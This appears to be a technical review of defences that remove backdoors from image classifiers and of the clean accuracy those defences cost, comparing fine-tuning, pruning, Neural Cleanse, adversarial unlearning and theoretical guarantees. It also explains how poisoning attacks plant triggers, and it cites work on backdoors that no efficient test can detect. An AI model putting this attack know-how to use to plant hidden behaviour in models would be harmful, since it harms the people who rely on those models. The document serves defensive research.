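# How much clean accuracy is lost when a backdoor is removed from a neural network

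## What a backdoor is and how the cost of removing it is scored

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds in during training. The network handles ordinary inputs normally, but when an input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger, the network gives the answer the attacker chose. Such a network is called backdoored or trojaned. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers that propose defences. Many of these defences change the weights of a trained network, and a change large enough to disable the trigger tends to affect how the network classifies ordinary inputs too, usually causing more mistakes.

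*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who pays an outside party to train a network and then tests it on held-back images. The test does not expose a backdoor, because none of those images carries the trigger. Gu and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. On clean digits, the backdoored networks had an error rate at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without a backdoor. On digits with the pixel, the backdoored networks returned the attacker's label more than 99.9% of the time.

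### Planting a backdoor

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. Take CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The attacker picks some of the training images, paints a patch of three by three pixels into the bottom-right corner of each, and changes their labels to "airplane". The other images stay as they were. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, write the poisoned image as

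$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1 - m) + p \odot m$$

where $x$ is the original image, $p$ the pattern, $m$ a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, and $\odot$ multiplication pixel by pixel. The patch covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels.

Training a network on this set in the normal way produces a classifier with a backdoor. The set contains thousands of frogs labelled "frog" and a smaller number of frogs with a patch, labelled "airplane". Only the patch separates the two groups, so the easiest way for the network to fit both sets of labels is to respond to the patch. The network still learns to recognise ordinary frogs from the unaltered images.

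The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker alters. It varies considerably across published experiments, even for this one trigger. On CIFAR-10, *BaDExpert* (2023) used 0.3% (150 images), *BAN* (2024) used 5% (2,500 images), and *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) used 10% (5,000 images). The backdoored model in that last paper classified 91.82% of clean test images correctly and sent 93.79% of triggered ones to the attacker's class. A higher poisoning rate generally makes the trigger more reliable, and Gu and colleagues found that it also raises the error on clean images.

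Five attacks recur in the results on removal:

- BadNets, the attack just described, pastes a fixed patch in a fixed place and changes the label.
- Blended, from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixes a whole second picture $k$, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, faintly into the image, as $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$ with $\alpha$ often set to 0.2.
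- SIG, from Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, adds faint sinusoidal stripes to images of the target class only and leaves their labels alone.
- WaNet, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bends the image slightly with a fixed, smooth distortion that people rarely notice.
- Input-Aware, from Nguyen and Tran's 2020 paper, uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each image, and a trigger made for one image does not work on another.

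The first three need access only to the training data. In WaNet and Input-Aware the attacker also runs the training.

Unlike the other attacks, SIG can noticeably lower a model's clean accuracy before any defence is applied. Its poisoned images keep their true labels, so the network isn't forced to use the stripes to explain a wrong label, and Barni and colleagues had to mark a larger share of images to make the attack work. They also warned that if the share grows too large, the network relies on the stripes and fails to learn what the class really looks like. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, a tenth of the training set, so a 10% poisoning rate puts stripes on every airplane. The SIG model that Zhu and colleagues attacked at that rate had a clean accuracy of 84.49%, some nine points below normal. That is about what a network would lose if it could no longer recognise an unmarked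 airplane. A defence that starts from such a model has plenty of room to raise its clean accuracy.

### What the defender has to work with

Most removal methods start from a trained model. The defender has its weights and a small set of trusted, unpoisoned examples, but does not have the full training data or know the trigger. The size of the trusted set is the clean-data budget. Zhu and colleagues allow 5% of the training data in their main comparison, and *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) also treats 5% as standard. On CIFAR-10 that is 2,500 images, or about 250 per class. This is too few to train an equally good network from scratch, so the defender tries to repair the suspect one.

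The defender can use the trusted set to estimate accuracy on ordinary inputs, but can't test whether the backdoor is gone without the trigger. Researchers can report both figures because they planted the backdoor themselves. A real defender has to decide how aggressively to repair the network with only an estimate of the accuracy lost.

Defences that act during training try to stop the backdoor from forming while the defender trains a network on a dataset that may be poisoned. Abad and colleagues classify nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed as post-training and 33% as in-training. The accuracy loss from a post-training defence is measured on one model, before and after the defence is applied. A training-time defence has no finished model to compare against, so its loss is the difference in accuracy between a training run with the defence and one without it. Results tables often list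 both kinds of loss side by side. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, for example, two of the methods train from scratch on the whole poisoned dataset, while the others repair a given model with the 5% of clean data. Other defences filter the data before training or screen inputs once the model is in use.

### Accuracy, attack success and the datasets

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The accuracy loss is clean accuracy before the defence minus clean accuracy after it, in percentage points, so a negative loss means accuracy rose. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's target class.

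Zhu and colleagues exclude test images that already belong to the target class when they compute ASR. Otherwise, every airplane with a patch that the model correctly classified as "airplane" would count as a successful attack, and a network without a backdoor would have an ASR of around 10% on CIFAR-10. Even with those images removed, its ASR would be slightly above zero. A network with 93.65% accuracy misclassifies 6.35% of images, and if those errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it assigns about 0.7% of images from other classes to the target class.

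A model with a low ASR may still misclassify triggered images. For example, it might stop labelling a frog with a patch "airplane" and label it "deer" instead. Robust accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that receive their true label. ASR and robust accuracy add up to at most 100%, and any shortfall is the share of triggered inputs assigned to some third class. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that this shortfall grows with the number of classes in the dataset, using *BackdoorBench*, a public benchmark that runs many attacks against many defences under common settings.

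Most of the benchmark's results come from four datasets. The last column of the table gives the clean accuracy that Wu and colleagues obtained by training PreAct-ResNet18 without an attack or special techniques. PreAct-ResNet18 is an 18-layer image classifier and the default network in much of this work.

| Dataset | Contents | Classes | Training / test images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
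| CIFAR-10 | everyday objects and animals | 10 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 93.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | the same kind of image, finer classes | 100 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 70.97% |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 39,209 / 12,630 | 98.11% |
| Tiny ImageNet | reduced photographs | 200 | 100,000 / 10,000 | 57.81% |

These baselines depend on the network as well as the data. On Tiny ImageNet, Wu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 44.94% for VGG19-BN, an older convolutional design, and 76.98% for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. An accuracy after defence therefore means little without knowing the dataset and the network.

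ImageNet-1K has a thousand classes and more than a million training photographs, which makes it closer to the scale of practical image recognition. It appears in only about 20% of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed. Over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so most of what is known about the clean accuracy lost in removing a backdoor comes from small images.

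### One number for two goals

A defence should bring ASR down and leave clean accuracy where it was. To rank methods on both at once, Zhu and colleagues introduced the defence effectiveness rating, or DER:

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{Acc}}) + 1}{2}$$

Here $\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}$ is the fall in attack success and $\Delta_{\mathrm{Acc}}$ the fall in clean accuracy, both as fractions. Suppose a defence lowers clean accuracy from 93.0% to 91.5% and ASR from 100% to 3%. The falls are 0.015 and 0.97, so DER is (0.97 − 0.015 + 1)/2 = 0.9775. If another model's accuracy rises from 90.0% to 92.0%, with the same fall in ASR, $\Delta_{\mathrm{Acc}}$ is −0.02. The max operation replaces this with zero, so DER is (0.97 − 0 + 1)/2 = 0.985, the same as if accuracy had not changed. Without the max operation, DER would be 0.995.

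Zhu and colleagues justify the clip by saying that clean accuracy rarely increases. Their own CIFAR-10 results fit this poorly, since plain fine-tuning raised clean accuracy against three of the ten attacks. On the SIG model, it raised accuracy from 84.49% to 90.47% and cut ASR from 97.87% to 5.74%. The paper reports a DER of 0.961 for this result, but the unclipped formula gives 0.991. When Xu and colleagues computed DER from BackdoorBench's published accuracies, the clip hid a gain in clean accuracy in 13 of the 15 results they examined for backdoored models that started out under-trained.

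A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. Neural Cleanse, which repairs a model only if it first detects a trigger, scored 0.5 against WaNet in tests by Zhu and colleagues because it left the model unchanged. The highest possible score depends on the attack's initial ASR. Zhu and colleagues' BadNets model began with an ASR of 93.79%, so even a perfect defence could not have scored above 0.969 on it. Wu and colleagues add a companion score that replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy, but it clips accuracy gains in the same way.

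A larger problem is that DER counts one point of clean accuracy the same as one point of ASR. Zhu and colleagues tested defenses against Trojan, another patch-trigger attack, on a backdoored model with 93.47% clean accuracy and an ASR of 99.99%. I-BAU, which retrains the model against worst-case perturbations, left it with 89.29% accuracy and an ASR of 0.54%. FT-SAM, the modified form of fine-tuning that the same paper proposes, left it with 92.75% accuracy and an ASR of 4.12%. I-BAU gets a slightly higher DER, 0.9763 against 0.9757, although its model makes nearly 50% more mistakes on ordinary images than FT-SAM's.

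Which of the two is better depends on how often triggers appear and how much harm each one does, and a fixed one-to-one weight cannot reflect either. If attacks are rare, the lower accuracy applies to almost every input and the lower ASR to very few. If a single successful attack would be a disaster, an ASR of 4% may be far too high. The separate accuracy and ASR columns are more useful than DER for judging what is lost in removal.

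Small accuracy losses also look smaller than they are. A fall from 93.0 to 91.5% subtracts only 0.0075 from DER, but on the CIFAR-10 test set it means 850 mistakes instead of 700, about 21% more. The same 1.5-point drop would raise the error rate from the GTSRB baseline of 1.89% to 3.39%, an increase of nearly 80%, while on Tiny ImageNet, where the network already gets 42% of images wrong, it would add less than 4% to the number of mistakes. These figures have limited precision, though, because the standard error for an accuracy near 93% on 10,000 test images is about a quarter of a point, not counting variation between training runs.

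## Why removing a backdoor can damage ordinary performance

A defender who knew the trigger could stamp it on clean images, keep their true labels and train the network to ignore it. A real defender has to aim at some substitute for the trigger. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, write the ideal repair as

$$\min_{\theta}\; R_{cl}(\theta) + \lambda R_{bd}(\theta)$$

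where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $R_{cl}$ for its error rate on clean images, $R_{bd}$ for its attack success rate and $\lambda$ for the importance of removal. Nobody can compute $R_{bd}$ without the trigger, so practical methods replace it with something measurable, such as how quiet a neuron is on clean images or how easily a small change to the input misleads the network. Clean accuracy falls when the substitute also covers things that the network uses to recognise ordinary images.

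### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the trusted images alone. For each batch, the defender computes the classification loss (usually cross-entropy) and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. None of the images carries the trigger, so the loss doesn't penalise the backdoor directly. The backdoor weakens as a side effect, when the weights that support it drift and training includes no poisoned images to restore them.

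How far the weights drift depends on how well the network already fits the trusted images. If the network gives an image's true class a probability $p$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that class's score is $p - 1$. The gradient's magnitude is therefore 0.01 for an image with $p = 0.99$ and 0.70 for one with $p = 0.30$, so a network that already classifies the trusted images confidently hardly changes.

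In BackdoorBench, fine-tuning changed the weights more at a 10% poisoning rate than at 5%. Wu and colleagues attributed this to a difference in starting loss. Before fine-tuning, the model attacked at 10% classified 92% of the clean fine-tuning data correctly, compared with 99% for the model attacked at 5%. Its loss therefore started higher, so it received larger updates. Larger updates are more likely to break the backdoor, but they also risk more damage to the network's ordinary performance.

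The defender can make each update larger by raising the learning rate. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on 500 clean images after a Blended attack. At a learning rate of 0.01, clean accuracy fell from 94.82% to 92.12%, and 47.17% of attacks still succeeded. At 0.02, the attack success rate fell to 10.20%, but clean accuracy fell to 88.98%.

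Wu and Wang suggest that large steps destroy features learned from the full training set (forgetting), and that the features the network learns in their place from a few images generalise poorly (overfitting). ResNet-18, the network in this experiment, has about 11 million weights, and many settings of them fit the 500 images perfectly but do badly on new ones. A defender who checks accuracy on the same 500 images will miss the damage. Distillation from a clean teacher is meant to limit the damage by giving the network a second source of guidance, while cloning trains a new student instead of repairing the old weights.

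### Fine-pruning and shared neurons

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on an observation by Gu and colleagues that triggered inputs activate neurons that stay inactive on clean ones. The defender runs clean images through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. The defender then prunes these neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean validation images drops by more than a chosen amount, and finally fine-tunes the remaining network.

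Liu and colleagues describe three phases of pruning. The first neurons removed respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) stay the same. The next neurons respond only to the trigger, so removing them lowers ASR without reducing clean accuracy. Pruning then removes neurons that respond to clean inputs, and clean accuracy falls.

Pruning should ideally stop at the end of the second phase, but the defender can't tell when that is, because ASR is unknown. The defender therefore prunes until accuracy falls, so some loss is built into the method. In the three networks that Liu and colleagues tested, the backdoor failed only after pruning had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. The size of the permitted drop sets the trade-off between removing the backdoor and keeping accuracy. With a limit of 4%, ASR fell from 99% to 0% in a face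 recogniser, from 77% to 13% in a speech recogniser and from 98% to 35% in a traffic-sign detector, so using the full allowance did not always remove the backdoor. Wang, Yao and colleagues report in *Neural Cleanse* that fine-pruning quickly degraded their own GTSRB model.

The three phases assume that each neuron serves either the trigger or ordinary images. A small example shows what happens when some serve both. Suppose a network sorts images into ten equally common classes and makes no mistakes on clean ones. The attacker's target is "airplane", and three groups of neurons feed the airplane score:

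$$z_{\text{airplane}} = 4T + 3S + 2A$$

- $T$ serves only the trigger. It equals 1 when the patch is present and 0 otherwise.
- $S$ is shared. It equals 1 when the patch is present or when the image shows an airplane.
- $A$ serves only the real class. It equals 1 for the half of airplane photos in which the wings are clearly visible, and 0 for everything else.

Every airplane photo also scores 1 for "bird". Of the photos from other classes, half are easy and score 5 for their true class, and the other half are hard and score 2. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

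With all the neurons present, the patch adds 4 + 3 = 7 to the airplane score. This exceeds both 5 and 2, so every attack succeeds. Without $T$, the patch adds only 3, so attacks still succeed on the hard photos but fail on the easy ones. Without $S$, it adds 4, and attacks succeed on the same photos. But removing $S$ also means that airplanes without visible wings score 0 for "airplane" and 1 for "bird", so the network gets half of all airplanes wrong, or 5% of all clean images.

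| Neurons removed | ASR | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on airplanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $T$ (trigger only) | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| $S$ (shared) | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| $T$ and $S$ | 0% | 95% | 50% |

No selection from these three groups brings ASR to zero and keeps clean accuracy at 100%. The five-point loss in average clean accuracy comes entirely from one class. Ranking neurons by clean activity would easily find $T$, because it is inactive on clean images. $S$ is active on one clean image in ten, much like a neuron devoted to a single class, so its clean activity does not look suspicious.

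To fix this by fine-tuning after pruning, the network would have to learn a new cue for the airplanes it now misses. Giving $A$ more weight wouldn't help, because $A$ is 0 for exactly those airplanes. A trusted set of 500 CIFAR-10 images contains only about 50 airplanes from which to learn the new cue.

Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can deliberately concentrate clean and backdoor behaviour on the same neurons. This pruning-aware attack defeats pruning alone, so they added fine-tuning to their defence. It is less clear how much the two behaviours share neurons in ordinary attacks. Accuracy can also fall because a method ranks neurons badly and deletes useful ones unrelated to the trigger. Shared neurons and bad ranking produce the same drop in a pruning curve, but a better ranking can fix only the second problem.

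### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse is designed to recover the trigger. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a backdoor acts as a shortcut, so a small patch is enough to move an image of any class into the attacker's target class, while moving every image into some other class should take a much larger change.

For each class in turn, the method searches for the smallest patch that makes the network classify clean images from all the other classes as that class. GTSRB has 43 classes, so this takes 43 searches. If one patch is unusually small compared with the others, the defender takes its class to be the target and the patch to be an approximation of the trigger. The defender then repairs the network by stamping the patch on trusted images, keeping their true labels and fine-tuning on them, or by pruning the neurons that the patch activates.

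A good reconstruction of the trigger lets training act directly on the backdoor, so the other weights don't need to change as much. But the defender still trains on few images, which carries the same risks as plain fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues note that the reconstructed patch may be smaller than the real trigger or look different, because the search looks for the smallest patch that works. If the search has instead picked up part of a real object, training teaches the network to ignore features it needs to classify clean images.

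The cut-off for "unusually small" determines whether Neural Cleanse repairs a model at all. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used a score of 2 on a standard outlier test when running Neural Cleanse for comparison. With a stricter cut-off, the method repairs fewer clean models needlessly but misses more backdoors. If it finds no outlier, it leaves the model unchanged, so no accuracy is lost and any backdoor remains.

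### Adversarial neuron pruning

Wu and Wang looked for a better way to rank neurons than by their activity on clean images. They multiplied each neuron's weights by $1+\delta$ and its bias (a constant that the neuron adds to its input) by $1+\xi$, and chose the values of $\delta$ and $\xi$ that raised the loss on clean images the most, subject to a limit $\epsilon$ on their size. Under the same limit, backdoored networks made more mistakes than a clean one. In most of these mistakes, the network chose the attacker's target class, although no image contained the trigger. Their explanation is that a backdoor neuron normally outputs almost nothing on a clean image, but a small increase in its weights or bias can switch it on.

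Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) turns this into a search for neurons to delete. Each neuron gets a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and the method solves

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \Big[ \alpha\, L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\xi \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\, (1+\xi)\odot b\big) \Big]$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, $n$ is the number of neurons and $L$ is the average loss on the trusted images. The first term keeps the pruned network accurate. The second keeps it accurate even under the worst small disturbance of its neurons, which is hard to achieve while backdoor neurons remain. The algorithm alternates between one step that makes the disturbance worse and one step that adjusts the masks. Finally, it sets the weights of every neuron with a mask below 0.2 to zero, but keeps the biases to avoid further harm to clean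 accuracy. ResNet-18 has only 4,810 neurons to mask, so a few hundred images are much more effective for learning the masks than for fine-tuning 11 million weights.

A higher coefficient $\alpha$ gives more weight to clean accuracy and less to removing the backdoor. Wu and Wang use 0.2. When they set $\alpha$ to 1, which removes the disturbance, pruning the lowest-ranked neurons still broke a BadNets backdoor once more than 5% of neurons were pruned, but clean accuracy began to fall significantly at the same point. They conclude that the ranking mixed backdoor neurons with useful ones. With the disturbance, clean accuracy stayed high as pruning continued. Much of the loss in this experiment therefore came from poor ranking rather than from neurons that the backdoor and the real classes shared.

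The limit $\epsilon$ also matters. With a limit of 0.1 and a Blended backdoor, a single-step search for the worst disturbance led ANP to prune 159 neurons and left ASR at 65.19%. A ten-step search led it to prune 259 neurons and cut ASR to 0.90%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.62% to 92.72%. At a limit of 0.4, ANP pruned 296 neurons with the longer search instead of 233, but ASR rose from 0.46% to 31.34%. According to Wu and Wang, a strong disturbance makes so many neurons look sensitive that the method can no longer identify the ones behind the backdoor. Clean networks also have some sensitive neurons, so ANP can prune neurons even when there is no backdoor.

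How many neurons can be pruned without hurting accuracy depends on the network's design. ResNet-18 had to lose about 5% of its neurons before ASR became low, but MobileNet-V2, a much smaller network, suffered a large drop in accuracy when more than 5% were pruned. It also depends on which layer is pruned. In a four-layer network for handwritten digits, pruning two neurons in the second layer left an ASR of 0.43% and a clean accuracy of 99.04%, while pruning 150 neurons in the fully connected layer left an ASR of 4.42% and a clean accuracy of only 92.48%. The backdoor was evidently much easier to separate from digit recognition in the second layer than in the fully connected layer.

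### Adversarial unlearning

I-BAU, the method of Zeng and colleagues, merges the search for a trigger with the repair. It solves

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{\|\delta\| \le C_\delta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the $n$ trusted images and their labels, and $\delta$ is a single pattern that the method adds to every image. The inner search looks for the pattern, no larger than $C_\delta$, that causes the highest loss. The outer step changes the weights so that images carrying the pattern still get their true labels. Neural Cleanse does much the same, but it finishes the search before it starts the repair.

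Simply alternating the two steps gave Zeng and colleagues erratic results over 20 runs. The inner search never finds the exact worst pattern, and that pattern shifts whenever the weights change. I-BAU takes the shift into account. If $H(\delta,\theta)$ is the loss in the formula above and $\delta(\theta)$ the pattern found for weights $\theta$, the full gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta H(\delta(\theta),\theta) + \big(\nabla\delta(\theta)\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_\delta H(\delta(\theta),\theta)$$

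in which the gradients of $H$ treat its two arguments separately. The first term is what plain alternation uses. The second measures how the pattern responds to a change in the weights. It would vanish if the search had reached an exact peak inside the size limit, so it matters because the search stops early. I-BAU approximates it, which is where the "implicit hypergradient" in the paper's title comes from.

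The objective has no separate term for clean accuracy, but it indirectly protects accuracy on the trusted images, though not on others. An all-zero pattern is always allowed, so the worst-case loss on the trusted images can never be lower than their clean loss. The worst pattern may also resemble a feature of a real class rather than the trigger, and a network that learns to ignore it then has less evidence for recognising that class.

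Zeng and colleagues found that raising the limit $C_\delta$ hardly changed clean accuracy, even though a larger limit covers more triggers and demands more of the network. They tried limits of 0.5, 5, 10 and 20, and no limit at all, against a trigger of size 8.7 on GTSRB. Limits above the trigger's size removed the backdoor. They therefore recommend a large limit, but the test covers a single attack on an easy dataset. The number of rounds may matter more on harder tasks. Against a CIFAR-10 attack that mapped every class to a different one, I-BAU needed many rounds to bring ASR below 10%, and by then clean accuracy had fallen from 86.38% to a little above 80%.

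Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU), from Wei and colleagues, allows a different pattern for each image. An adversarial example is an image with a small change meant to mislead the network, and training a network to classify such images correctly is a common defence against them. If the trigger is small enough to count as one of the allowed changes, a network that resists all of them also resists the trigger. But resisting all of them is far more than backdoor removal requires. Many adversarial examples have nothing to do with the backdoor, and training on them is known to lower clean accuracy.

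Wei and colleagues point out that a trigger that still works after repair must fool the original model and the repaired one in the same way. SAU keeps a frozen copy of the backdoored model and searches, for each trusted image $x$, for a changed version $\tilde{x}$ that both models assign to the same wrong class. It then updates the repaired model to lower

$$\lambda_1 L_{cl}(x, y) \;-\; \lambda_2\, \mathbb{1}[\tilde{y} \ne y]\, \log\big(1 - p_{\tilde{y}}(\tilde{x})\big)$$

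where $L_{cl}$ is the ordinary loss on the clean image, $\tilde{y}$ is the frozen model's answer for $\tilde{x}$, and $p_{\tilde{y}}$ is the probability that the repaired model gives to that answer. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\tilde{y} \ne y]$ switches the second term off when the frozen model is right. The ratio of $\lambda_2$ to $\lambda_1$ trades removal against accuracy, and Wei and colleagues set both to 1.

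The second term penalizes the repaired model for agreeing with the backdoored one but doesn't reward it for predicting the true label. To see what the search and the training step each contribute, Wei and colleagues replaced them, separately and together, with their counterparts from ordinary adversarial training. The table gives their results for BadNets on Tiny ImageNet, where the backdoored model in their main comparison had a clean accuracy of 56.23%.

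| Search for changed images | Training demand | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| fool both models alike | differ from backdoored model (SAU) | 50.60% | 0.27% |
| fool both models alike | give the true label | 37.21% | 0.30% |
| ordinary | differ from backdoored model | 53.05% | 28.57% |
| ordinary | give the true label | 46.66% | 2.48% |

With SAU's search, requiring the true label lowers clean accuracy by another 13 points and does not improve ASR. This is the clearest evidence in these papers of where the loss arises, because the variants differ in one component at a time and each result is an average over five runs. Clean accuracy fell by similar amounts with Blended and a third attack. However, part of the clean accuracy that SAU preserves with its looser requirement comes from allowing wrong predictions on triggered images. After SAU repaired a Blended model on Tiny ImageNet,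 ASR was 0.06%, but only 25.27% of triggered images received their true label.

SAU also limits the size of its changes, which Wei and colleagues capped at 0.2 per pixel value. WaNet's distortion averages 0.172 on CIFAR-10 and 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet, and SAU removed WaNet only on CIFAR-10. A higher limit would allow changes as large as the Tiny ImageNet distortion, but the network would then have to withstand larger changes to every training image.

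### When the trigger resembles a real feature

Each of these methods relies on some assumption about how a backdoor differs from the rest of what a network has learned. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that such an assumption is unavoidable. They pasted pictures of hats onto some of the cat photos in ImageNet without changing the labels. A network trained on these photos tended to answer "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. The hats worked as a trigger, even though each altered image was a plausible, correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat.

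An attacker may not need to change the data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photo makes an ordinary ImageNet classifier likely to predict "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10. Like a planted trigger, added antlers cause images from many classes to be classified as one, but antlers are also good evidence for a deer. A defence that removes every pattern with this effect would make the network worse at recognising deer. The antlers correspond to the shared neurons $S$ in the example above.

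Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to say definitively which features are backdoors without knowing how natural images are distributed or something about the attack. They propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training data. If a natural feature is stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and a defence has no basis for singling out the planted one.

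The argument is about finding poisoned examples in a training set, and it doesn't establish how much accuracy must be lost when a backdoor is removed. Most benchmark triggers are also easier to remove than hats. A checkered patch in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image isn't evidence for any real class, so in principle a network can stop responding to it without losing accuracy.

### Removal with a mathematical guarantee

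Cryptography gives another reason to doubt that backdoors can be detected. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed that a malicious trainer can produce a model that misclassifies any input after a slight change, which can be found with a secret key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish this model from an honestly trained one.

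*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that removal is still sometimes possible. The proof builds on an old technique for correcting a faulty program without finding out which inputs it gets wrong. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find $x + y$, the technique picks a random number $u$, uses the program to compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then uses it again to add the two results. At least one of the three calls is wrong at most about 45% of the time, so repeating the procedure with fresh random numbers and taking the majority answer almost always gives the right sum.

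Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to a model that is accurate on average but may be malicious on chosen inputs. Their definition of secure removal has two parts. If the supplied model's error is at most $\varepsilon_0$, the repaired model's error must be at most $\varepsilon_1$, except with negligible probability. The repaired model must also be essentially the same as one drawn from a distribution that does not depend on the supplied model, so the attacker's choices have no meaningful effect on it. The defender can use random samples to verify that the supplied model's error is at most $\varepsilon_0$, but must assume that the true labels follow a sufficiently simple rule.

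They prove this for three kinds of rule:

- **Fourier-heavy functions.** The inputs are strings of $n$ values of ±1, all equally likely. Any function of such strings is a weighted sum of products of the inputs, and it is $\tau$-heavy if every non-zero weight is at least $\tau$ in size. Small decision trees are an example. If the supplied model has a squared error of order $\tau^2$, so does the repaired one. The method queries the model to find out which products matter, then estimates their weights afresh from clean samples.
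- **Linear functions.** The inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region in $n$ dimensions. If the supplied model is within $\delta/20n$ of the true label on most inputs, the repaired prediction is within $\delta$ of the ideal one on every input, including any that the attacker picks.
- **Polynomials of degree $d$.** The setting is the same, but the tolerance grows by a factor of order $(nd^2)^d$.

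For linear functions, removing the backdoor makes predictions less precise. The error tolerance becomes $20n$ times wider, though the share of inputs on which the prediction misses its tolerance barely changes. Precision falls because the method infers the label of an input $x^*$ from the model's labels at other points, since the model's output at $x^*$ may be malicious. It queries the model at two random points that lie on a line with $x^*$ and extends the straight line through their labels back to $x^*$. It repeats this with new points and takes the median.

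In many dimensions, almost all of a region's volume lies near its boundary, so both points tend to be far from $x^*$ and close to each other. Suppose they lie at distances 0.9 and 1.0 from $x^*$, and the model's answer is $e$ too high at the first and $e$ too low at the second. Extending the line through these answers back to $x^*$ gives an error of $19e$. The gap between the points shrinks roughly as $1/n$, so the error grows in proportion to $n$. If the noise in the true labels is harmless and the defender has some clean samples, a refined version reduces this growth to about $n^{9/10}$.

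These guarantees are far from applying to deep image classifiers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and with $n = 3{,}072$ the basic linear method would need a supplied model accurate to about 0.0000016 to guarantee a prediction within 0.1. For polynomials of degree 2, the growth factor is around 150 million. Nobody expects a label such as "frog" to be close to a linear or low-degree function of the pixels, either.

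The assumption about inputs fits even worse, because the proofs rely on querying the model at random points drawn from the same distribution as real inputs, and they take that distribution to be uniform. Pixel values drawn uniformly at random look like static, and we can't infer a classifier's answers on static from its accuracy on photographs. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models. The theorems do not cover fine-tuning, pruning or adversarial unlearning, and they neither guarantee a small accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 nor show that a loss is unavoidable.

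## Losses reported in the papers that introduced the methods

Researchers who propose a removal method usually test it on models they have backdoored themselves, alongside a few older methods. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, used six attacks, five on CIFAR-10 and one on GTSRB, and gave every method the same 5% of clean training data. They compared four methods:

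- plain fine-tuning
- fine-pruning
- mode connectivity repair (MCR), which uses the clean data to train a path of accurate networks between two sets of weights, then picks a network partway along it
- neural attention distillation (NAD), their own method, which fine-tunes the backdoored network while pulling its internal attention maps towards those of an already fine-tuned copy

Before any defence, the six models had an average clean accuracy of 83.50% and an average ASR of 99.04%.

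| Method | Average accuracy loss (points) | Average ASR after defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2.89 | 37.36% |
| Fine-pruning | 3.00 | 67.00% |
| MCR | 3.69 | 25.59% |
| NAD | 2.66 | 7.22% |

The four losses are within about a point of one another, but the share of attacks that still succeeded (the attack success rate, or ASR) ranged from 7% to 67%. On the BadNets model, fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by 4.51 points and left ASR at 99.73%, while NAD lowered it by 4.48 points and left ASR at 4.77%.

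A small loss can also mean that a method removed little of the backdoor. CL, one of the six attacks, is clean-label like SIG, meaning that its poisoned images keep their true labels. Against CL, fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by 0.70 points but left the attack success rate (ASR) at 75.08%. NAD lowered clean accuracy by 2.09 points and reduced ASR to 9.18%.

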